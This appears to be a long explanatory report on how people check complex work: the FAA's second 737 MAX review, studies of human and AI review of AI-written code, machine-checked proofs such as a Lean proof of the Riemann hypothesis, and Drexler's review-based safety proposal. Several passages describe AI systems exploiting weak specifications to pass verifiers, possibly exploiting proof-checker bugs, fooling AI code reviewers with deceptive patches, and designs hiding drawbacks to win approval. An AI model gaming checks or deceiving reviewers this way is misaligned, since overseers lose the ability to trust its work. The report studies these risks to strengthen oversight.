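The FAA made every decision about whether the new design met its rules, delegating none to Boeing. More than 40 of its staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. By comparison, the 24 engineers in the office that oversees Boeing would work about 48,000 hours in a year, at 2,000 hours each. Crews from airlines that flew the MAX took part in simulator tests, and other countries' regulators examined the same data from Boeing.

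Boeing now had to show that safe flight would not depend on how quickly pilots carried out an emergency procedure. It made three main changes to MCAS:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on both fatal flights were far larger.
- It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

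The new review also found problems that had played no known part in the crashes. Simulator tests showed that a very unlikely failure in a flight-control computer required pilots to respond quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two computers. Some wires in the stabilizer system were too close together to meet FAA rules. The Technical Advisory Board noticed that Boeing's main safety assessment had not formally considered how MCAS and the stabilizer would interact with the spoilers, the panels on the wings that reduce lift. The board accepted Boeing's further analysis of these interactions.

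These discoveries suggest that the first review missed other problems besides the danger from MCAS. The FAA gave the second review far more attention but still relied heavily on Boeing's data. It ran about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests itself and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests.

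## Human review of code written by AI

The FAA could keep more than 40 people working on one aircraft until they were satisfied with it. Software companies that use AI to write code are in a harder position because the amount of code to review grows much faster than the number of people who can review it.

### A company where AI came to write most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company during a push to use AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed per month. The company did not limit developers' use of its AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

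By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company was labeling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

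Automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra ones mostly by doubling the number they approved without comment.

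The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that received a human comment grew by about two thirds, which means reviewers commented on more pull requests than before but on a smaller share of the total.

When He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company eventually reduced its overall waiting times by sending fewer changes to careful human review, but changes that received human comments stayed slow.

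### Why reverts and later fixes did not rise

If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, less human review should have led to more problems later. He and colleagues looked for signs of this in two places.

One measure was the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change. That share fell slightly. The researchers didn't trace which change each revert undid, so the count can't show whether developers undid AI-written changes more often than others. The count also misses faulty changes that developers didn't notice or found easier to repair than to undo.

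For each accepted pull request, the researchers also checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same code base within seven days. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests than after others. This could mean that AI-written code has more bugs, or that developers who are using AI heavily open more pull requests of every kind.

The researchers therefore added a *placebo* comparison, using an outcome that faulty code should not affect. They chose new features, because a bug in earlier code gives developers no reason to add one. Code authors also opened new-feature pull requests 4.8 points more often after AI-written changes. In the researchers' statistical model, the increase in fixes was only 0.3 points larger than the increase in new features, well within the range of chance.

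This comparison can't detect a small effect. Authors opened a fix within a week after about 45 percent of all pull requests, so most of the fixes were probably unrelated to the preceding change. The reported p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so an extra two in every 100 AI-written changes could have led to a fix without the researchers detecting it. The comparison also leaves out fixes by other people and faults found later. Extending the period to 14 days gave a similar result.

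It compares AI-written changes with other changes made by the same developer in the same month, and both kinds had lost human review to about the same extent. It can therefore suggest that AI-written code was no faultier than other code under the same review, but only trends across the whole company can provide evidence on whether it could do with less human review.

The growth in bug fixes is less reassuring than the revert rate. According to the researchers' model, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired new faults in AI-written code, or old faults that nobody had had time to fix. Part of the increase may not be real, because the researchers identified fixes mainly by their titles, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify.

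The company may have seen no obvious harm because AI-written code was about as good as code written by people. It went through no more rounds of revision than theirs, and reviewers accepted it just as often. But developers may also have used AI for safer changes, since nobody assigned tasks to it at random.

Automated reviewers may also have caught problems that human reviewers now missed. This is plausible because the best AI reviewer tested by Yang and colleagues caught about four fifths of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. However, the company introduced automated review for nearly everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of developers without it.

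Another possibility is that many faults had not yet been found. The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended. In the PROBE data on open-source bugs, fixes from the first 18 months made up about a third or less of the total expected over ten years.

Human reviewers may not have been catching many serious faults to begin with. They initially commented on only 39 percent of pull requests, and at Microsoft only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. If reviewers caught a defect in 15 percent of the pull requests they commented on, the fall in the share with comments from 39 to 21 percent would let through roughly three more defects per 100 pull requests. That could matter a great deal if one were a vulnerability, but it would barely change the revert rate,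 since developers fix most defects without undoing the whole change.

The data can't separate these explanations, and more than one may be true. He and colleagues conclude only that they found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That conclusion seems right, but it is much weaker than showing that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The company's conditions were also unusually favorable, with generous budgets and many new code bases.

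### More code and fewer comments in open-source AI projects

The same strain appears in public projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code review at 224 organizations that develop AI in the open. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they found no trace of AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17 percent of pull requests showed signs of AI use. The true share must be higher, because many developers who use AI leave no trace of it.

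People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI, the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted contributors equally instead of pull requests. A few prolific contributors whose AI-written changes got little review could produce this pattern, even if the typical contributor's AI-written changes got as much review as anyone's work.

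The researchers treated the 42 busiest accounts separately, each of which had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. That volume suggests automation, though not necessarily AI. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of the pull requests from these accounts, down from about half in early 2024. Part of that fall came from changes in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40 percent in projects active throughout.

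Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46 percent for other changes.

Reviewers may have been working as hard as before, even though they wrote fewer comments per line. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the number per line would have fallen to about 35 percent of its old level (1 / 2.83). This is close to the observed fall, though partly by luck, because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of people. The match still suggests that reviewers' total attention stayed roughly constant as the amount of code grew. Similarly, the typical reviewer at the company studied by He and colleagues kept commenting on about three pull requests a month.

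The drop for code without signs of AI is harder to explain. Some of that code was probably AI-written too. The same people review both kinds, so many AI-written changes can leave them with less attention for other code. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention. If AI tools make fewer style mistakes, reviewers have less to say even when they read just as carefully.

Private companies may have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 percent of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

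One proposed remedy is the *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible about how it works, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail this standard, auditing 17 projects chosen at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷).

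No company has tried this yet. It would test whether people understand the code, which is easier to establish than whether the code is safe. Boeing's engineers could have explained how MCAS worked, but they were still wrong about how pilots would respond to it.

### AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from AI, and 16 percent had some visible human involvement.

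These figures reflect the projects as much as AI, because many open-source projects review very little code, whoever wrote it. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the AI-written ones and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones.

Among the reviewed pull requests, people worked without any AI reviewer on 25 percent of the human-written ones but only 8 percent of the AI-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones.

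Excluding these instructions and other automated commands, people wrote about 40 percent fewer comments per pull request on AI-written code than on human-written code (about 0.43 versus 0.74). The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The counts also include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM", which the researchers could not reliably separate from real criticism.

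A project that counted every human comment as oversight would therefore overestimate how much oversight it had, since some comments, such as telling an agent to rerun a test, take no understanding of the code. The records can also understate oversight, because a maintainer may read a change carefully and accept it without commenting. Duma and colleagues did not measure how many faults these reviews caught.

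### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

Some companies require developers to label AI-written code, partly so that reviewers will take more care with it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how such a label affects the way people read code. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each.

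All the code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it. The researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference had to come from the label or the prompt.

Participants spent longer looking at labeled code. The difference was negligible for very short or simple passages, but they looked at one 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60 percent. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants read labeled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

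That conclusion relies heavily on a single measure. Reading the same lines twice at the same pace is more thorough in an important sense, but the length of the jumps would not show it. Some of the extra time may also have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants said they used. Several treated the prompt as a statement of what the code had to do, which could help them notice a mismatch but not a mistake in the prompt itself.

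Twelve participants also said the labels changed the criteria they used to judge the code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A label could therefore lead a reviewer who trusts AI to pay less attention to logic errors, which do the most harm.

Authorship labels can influence decisions as well as attention. Iannone and colleagues analyzed 93 valid responses from the experiment with pairs of AI-written security fixes. Participants switched to the other fix in 17 percent of cases when they were told that AI had written the one they chose, and in 6 percent when they were told that a person had. The 14 professionals switched equally often either way, but they made only 56 choices in total, too few to rule out a difference.

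Neither experiment measured whether reviewers detect faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files to make the task realistic but deliberately did not score whether reviewers found them. In the other experiment, all the security fixes worked, so there were no faulty fixes to detect.

Looking longer might still help. An earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues cite, found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But they could have looked longer because they already suspected those lines. Any benefit may also fade as AI-written code becomes normal, because reviewers can't use an AI label to decide where to take extra care when a company puts it on 90 percent of its changes.

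### Giving reviewers a list of problems from an AI

A more direct way to help overloaded reviewers is to have an AI read the code first. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who completed 72 reviews. The researchers planted 48 problems in programs 75 to 528 lines long. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

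The developers did some reviews alone. They started others with a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or discard. For a third set, they received a review that correctly listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

Developers working alone found half of the planted problems in the median review. Those who started with GPT-4's review also found half. GPT-4 had listed 42 percent of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very little to its list. If they had searched as well as those working alone, and had missed problems independently of GPT-4, the two together would have found about

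1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71 percent.

The benefit of GPT-4's review was lost because it steered developers' attention. Those who started with it mostly stayed near the places it mentioned, and together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked without it. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. GPT-4 had missed some serious faults, such as a program converting numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

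Developers did not save time either, even with the complete list, because they had to check each item against the code. On average, they kept 89 percent of GPT-4's points. They also correctly kept nearly all the items on the complete list, since every item was real. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of whether they would have rejected a convincing false alarm.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing human reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This sensible precaution preserves the main advantage of a second reviewer, which is that they look in different places. But it would take longer, so a team with a growing backlog may be reluctant to adopt it.

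AI help does not always narrow the search this way. In the earlier experiment with a five-minute limit, engineers with an AI assistant did much better than those without one. But the code was short and most of the flaws were well known, so a reviewer who simply followed the AI would have done well.

OpenAI had more encouraging results in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The people thus mainly removed false alarms, which was also one of the benefits of inspection meetings at Lucent.

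The models in these experiments are now old. A better AI reviewer would miss fewer faults, so following its list would do less harm on average. But people who check only the places it lists will still overlook any faults it misses.

### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (November 2026) tested newer models on 90 *patches*, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for real problems in Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but stricter tests and a later check of the results showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

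Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at three settings that control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the surrounding code, run it and write their own tests, but could not see the official fix or the tests used for scoring. The table shows how many wrong patches they accepted.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
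|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort clearly helped Opus and Haiku, but the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. No model caught much more than half of the wrong patches at any setting. The models were fairly good at accepting correct patches, with 27 false alarms in 315 reviews (about 9 percent). When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the actual defect.

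A reviewer like this is useful but misses many faults. The researchers found that the stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, or 100 out of 600. Opus at high effort would accept 45 of those 100 wrong patches, along with about 457 of the 500 correct ones if its false alarm rate is 9 percent. Wrong patches would then make up 9 percent of the accepted patches, down from 17 percent before the review.

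The models may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have specified the behavior that the stricter test checks, so a careful reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Without those 32, extra effort no longer shows a clear benefit, but the remaining 23 wrong patches are too few to detect a moderate difference.

Familiarity with the code did not seem to help Opus. Django is open source, and Opus could reproduce parts of some official fixes from memory, but it tended to accept wrong patches more often for the problems whose fixes it remembered. This is surprising because memory of old benchmarks usually makes a model look better than it is.

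Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software has an AI review every change before developers can submit it. They would presumably have preferred to find such reviews reliable, which makes the conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard more believable. The researchers did not give the patches to human reviewers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. A detection rate of 55 percent is close to the average quoted for human inspections, but these faults were probably harder to find than average, since a set of tests had already missed each one.

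All of these patches were honest attempts to solve a problem. Shen and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI judged security patches built to deceive it and averaged only 55.4 percent accuracy. An attacker could also try a patch on the reviewer before submitting it. In the Django experiment, a review by Opus cost about nine cents on average, so an attacker could make a hundred attempts for less than ten dollars.

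## Machine-checked proof and what people must still read

An attacker who can try a hundred patches on an AI reviewer may well find one it accepts. This approach should fail against a *proof checker*, a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows the rules of logic. A false statement has no valid proof, so extra attempts don't help unless the checker has a bug.

### How a proof checker works

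A formal proof spells out every step, down to rules such as "if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true". Checking one is tedious but takes no insight, so a computer can do it. The computer compares each step with the rule it is supposed to follow and rejects the whole proof if one step doesn't fit.

Lean is the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks each proof. Other programs help people write proofs, but the kernel rechecks their output, so a mistake in those programs should not let a false proof through. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the proof was written by a careful mathematician or an AI trying to cheat.

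People therefore don't have to read the proof. They still have to examine five other things:

- the statement proved, which may differ from the one intended
- the definitions it uses, since a theorem about prime numbers is worthless if the file defines "prime" wrongly
- the axioms, which are the statements the proof assumes (anyone can prove a theorem in one line by assuming it)
- the checker, which may have bugs
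- for software and machines, the match between the mathematical model and the real thing

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the points where a certain function, ζ (zeta), equals zero have a real part of ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. It has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Fagan suggested reading code at 150 lines an hour. At that rate, one person working full time would need about 57 years to read the proof once. Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and promised to write it up properly later.

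The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

1. Is the statement right? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described. Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit the proof, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out.
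2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof file.
3. Does it prove that statement? The community put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on the exported file, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

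Mathematicians outside Anthropic also ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026) at MIT compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a tampered definition (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026) at the University of Waterloo searched every file for hidden assumptions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Both found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

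Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had written the proof. Both published what others need to repeat the checks, so this is less worrying than it would be if everyone had to rely on the tool's reports. The fastest of Sutherland's checkers took just over three minutes to check the whole proof.

### Twenty-four lines to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines that a person must read to know what the files prove, or 24 with the list of axioms. These lines cover five theorems, including a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis itself takes only two lines.

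The count is a little misleading, because those lines use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere, and experts had to check those definitions too. Even a two-line statement can be hard to get right. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, but ζ is undefined at 1, so Mathlib assigns it a value there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude that point, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission. If the assigned value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis was true.

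A statement that is accidentally false does limited harm, because anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it.

A statement that is accidentally too easy is much worse. Suppose someone added the condition that *c* = *a* + *b*. The theorem would then be trivial, because (*a* + *b*)ⁿ is always larger than *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ. The checker would accept a proof a few lines long, and only a person who read the statement would realize that it wasn't Fermat's.

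### Confirming a much shorter version

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can build it in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

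Reviewers had almost nothing new to read, because the file of statements was identical to the old one. If programmers replaced nearly all of a large program, by contrast, reviewers would have to start again. Rubinstein simply reran the checks. By November 26, all 794 files had compiled, the axioms were the same three, and all six checkers had accepted the proof. The university's computers did not allow the usual protection against malicious code, but Sutherland's runs with that protection gave the same result.

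The two versions use different releases of Mathlib, so the same words could in principle have different meanings in each. Sutherland found that the main definitions matched but some of the underlying ones did not, and had not formally checked that the two sets of definitions were equivalent. Each version passed its own checks, so any difference in meaning would affect only whether they prove exactly the same thing.

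The certification lets mathematicians know that the result is correct before anyone can explain the proof fully. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of several AI models, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still took 13 steps for granted.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce and publish an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it.

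de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to examine one part of the proof, and Kumar's version of nanoda, which was a week old, examined that part but missed what was wrong with it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report of the kernel bug. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

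In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) questioned whether second checkers were worth having and said he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in their favor. An OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

Separately written checkers protect well against accidents, since two unrelated bugs will rarely affect the same proof. They protect less well against someone looking for a proof that exploits both bugs at once. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

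Readers can also easily overcount independent checkers. The six that accepted the short Riemann proof represent about three independent designs. Two were versions of Lean's own kernel, and a third, lean4lean, copies part of that kernel's design and had the same bug in July. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, use the same method in different programming languages. The sixth, nanoda, has a separate design.

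Con-leche adds a different kind of protection, a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists the proof's assumptions, including that set theory is consistent and that the software that turns con-leche into a working program is correct. Con-ron exists mainly to guard against faults in that software. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under a Lean developer's close supervision. The same family of AI models therefore wrote both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it, which makes Nanoda's acceptance of the proof especially useful.

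The developer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, so the risk seems real.

### Statements too long to check easily

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had nearly all the definitions it needed. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

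The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the most complicated ones. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably leave out a real group and make the theorem false. The same reasoning would be weak for a theorem that a wrong definition could make easier to prove.

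Sometimes the formal code does not state the result that readers care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily have assumed it stated the theorem.

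A formal proof can also differ from the written proof even when the theorem is stated correctly. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found this in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The theorem holds as long as its formal statement is right, but the checker has not confirmed the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because ordinary language is too ambiguous. Experts can still settle how to translate particular statements, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

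### From one small system to 123 libraries

Software developers have used machine-checked proof for years, but it used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Verifying it took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

Anthropic describes a project in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

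The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on many generated inputs. Anthropic and its partner company, Theorem, turned these tests into formal statements. A fuzz test might try a billion inputs, but the proof covers every input up to 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The tests, like Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, existed before the proofs, which made it harder to choose a statement merely because it was easy to prove.

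The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of these bugs was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Claude had to fix some of the bugs before it could complete the proofs.

One of the proved properties is that a single-threaded test program, built from a library for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to the size limit. This is valuable, since reviewers of Chromium OS often missed memory errors that involved several files. But the property leaves a lot open:

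- The library could return wrong answers without crashing.
- Parts of the library that the test program never calls could still have memory errors.
- The library could fail on larger inputs or when several tasks use it at once.
- A version built for another kind of processor could behave differently. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.
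- A backdoor could obey anyone with a secret key without ever causing a memory error.

The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. The proofs for the 123 libraries therefore don't show that verification had become 123 times more productive. One of Claude's other proofs came closer to the seL4 standard by showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, followed the published specification for its data format.

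### Where verified systems still fail

A proof can be valid while the system around it is faulty. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that coordinate groups of computers, all with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

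Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols. A proof may assume, for example, that the network never delivers a message twice. The connecting code has to make that true, and the proof can't show whether it does.

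Three research systems are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs remained. But the pattern suggests that reviewers of a verified system should spend most of their time on its assumptions and its interfaces with unverified code. These parts are much smaller than the whole system, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The proof may also describe a simplified model instead of the code that people run. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of a blockchain's rules for checking account balances. The developers later proved that the C++ function matched the model. Without that second proof, a mistake in the C++ code could have gone unnoticed.

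### Checking the specification

Machine-checked proof suits theorems unusually well because proving the statement is the whole purpose. Mathematicians want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and two lines of Lean state exactly that hypothesis. A product has to serve people in unpredictable conditions, and its designers may not be able to write down everything it must do. The researchers who studied the PULPissimo chip had trouble writing down the required behavior even for bugs they already knew about.

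Even a simple specification can easily omit a requirement. If a specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. AI models trained to write programs that pass a verifier have learned to exploit weak specifications in this way, without solving the intended problem.

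In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but the examples from mathematics support their argument.

People can test a specification instead of just reading it. Artificial Wasteland removed each clause from the statements in the Riemann proof and worked out what changed. For example, without the clause that excludes −2, −4 and so on, the hypothesis is false, so the clause is necessary. Reviewers could test the sorting program's specification in a similar way, by writing several deliberately wrong programs, such as the one that returns an empty list, and checking whether the specification rules them out.

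Another method is to have two people write the specification separately and then prove the versions are equivalent. The Riemann files contain a second wording of the hypothesis, and Lean confirms that it is equivalent to Mathlib's. This method would catch a mistake in either version, but not an assumption that both writers share, such as Boeing's belief that pilots would respond within four seconds.

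## The dispute over relying on review to limit the effects of AI output

A proof checker needs a precise statement to check, and nobody can write one for most designs people might want from AI. Reviewers have to judge those designs in other ways, and one well-known proposal for keeping advanced AI safe depends partly on how well they do so.

### Drexler's design services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that developers could build AI far more capable than people as many *AI services* rather than as a single agent pursuing its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a limited task, such as translating a text, with limited resources and in a limited time.

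A design service would have several parts. One would discuss with customers what they want, and another would turn the answer into technical requirements. The core would then repeatedly propose, simulate and score designs. Designs that did well would still have to pass screening and a comparison with competing designs before anyone built them. Other AI systems would help people look for risks, and monitoring would continue after release.

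The part of the argument that concerns review has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The service affects the world only through the designs it delivers.
2. People or other systems examine each design before anyone uses it.
3. They catch the designs that would do serious harm.
4. The harm the service can do is therefore limited.

This is a simplification, because Drexler combines review with other safeguards. Drexler also concedes that "effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems", since people can get exactly what they asked for and still be worse off.

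The evidence on human review mostly concerns whether reviewers catch harmful designs, but some of it also casts doubt on whether they examine every design. At the company where AI came to write most of the code, about a third of pull requests eventually received no human review, and Louis Berger certified a bridge without analyzing its joints. Review also limits harm only if people act on what reviewers find, which the developers of OpenSSL and PHP often did not do. Whether a service can affect the world in some other way, such as by breaking into a computer, is a separate security question.

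Limiting an AI service's resources doesn't limit the effects of its designs. A service could spend an hour and a few dollars designing a chip that ends up in a billion phones.

### Designs made to win approval

Reviewers have a harder job if an AI service learns to produce whatever they will approve. Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by choosing carefully what they optimize.

Suppose a design is worth 10 points if people use it and has a 50 percent chance of approval when described honestly. A worse design, worth 8 points, has a 90 percent chance of approval with its drawback hidden. If developers score the service on the results it brings about, the honest design earns an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and the deceptive one 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If they instead score each design on how well it would work *if approved*, the honest one earns 10 points and the deceptive one 8, so the service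 gains nothing by misleading anyone.

The arithmetic is right, but developers have to know what each design is worth. If nobody notices the drawback, developers may give the worse design 10 points as well. Drexler also expects competition to favor AI systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice, much as it favors news that attracts attention, whether or not it is true.

### Whether checking is easier than making

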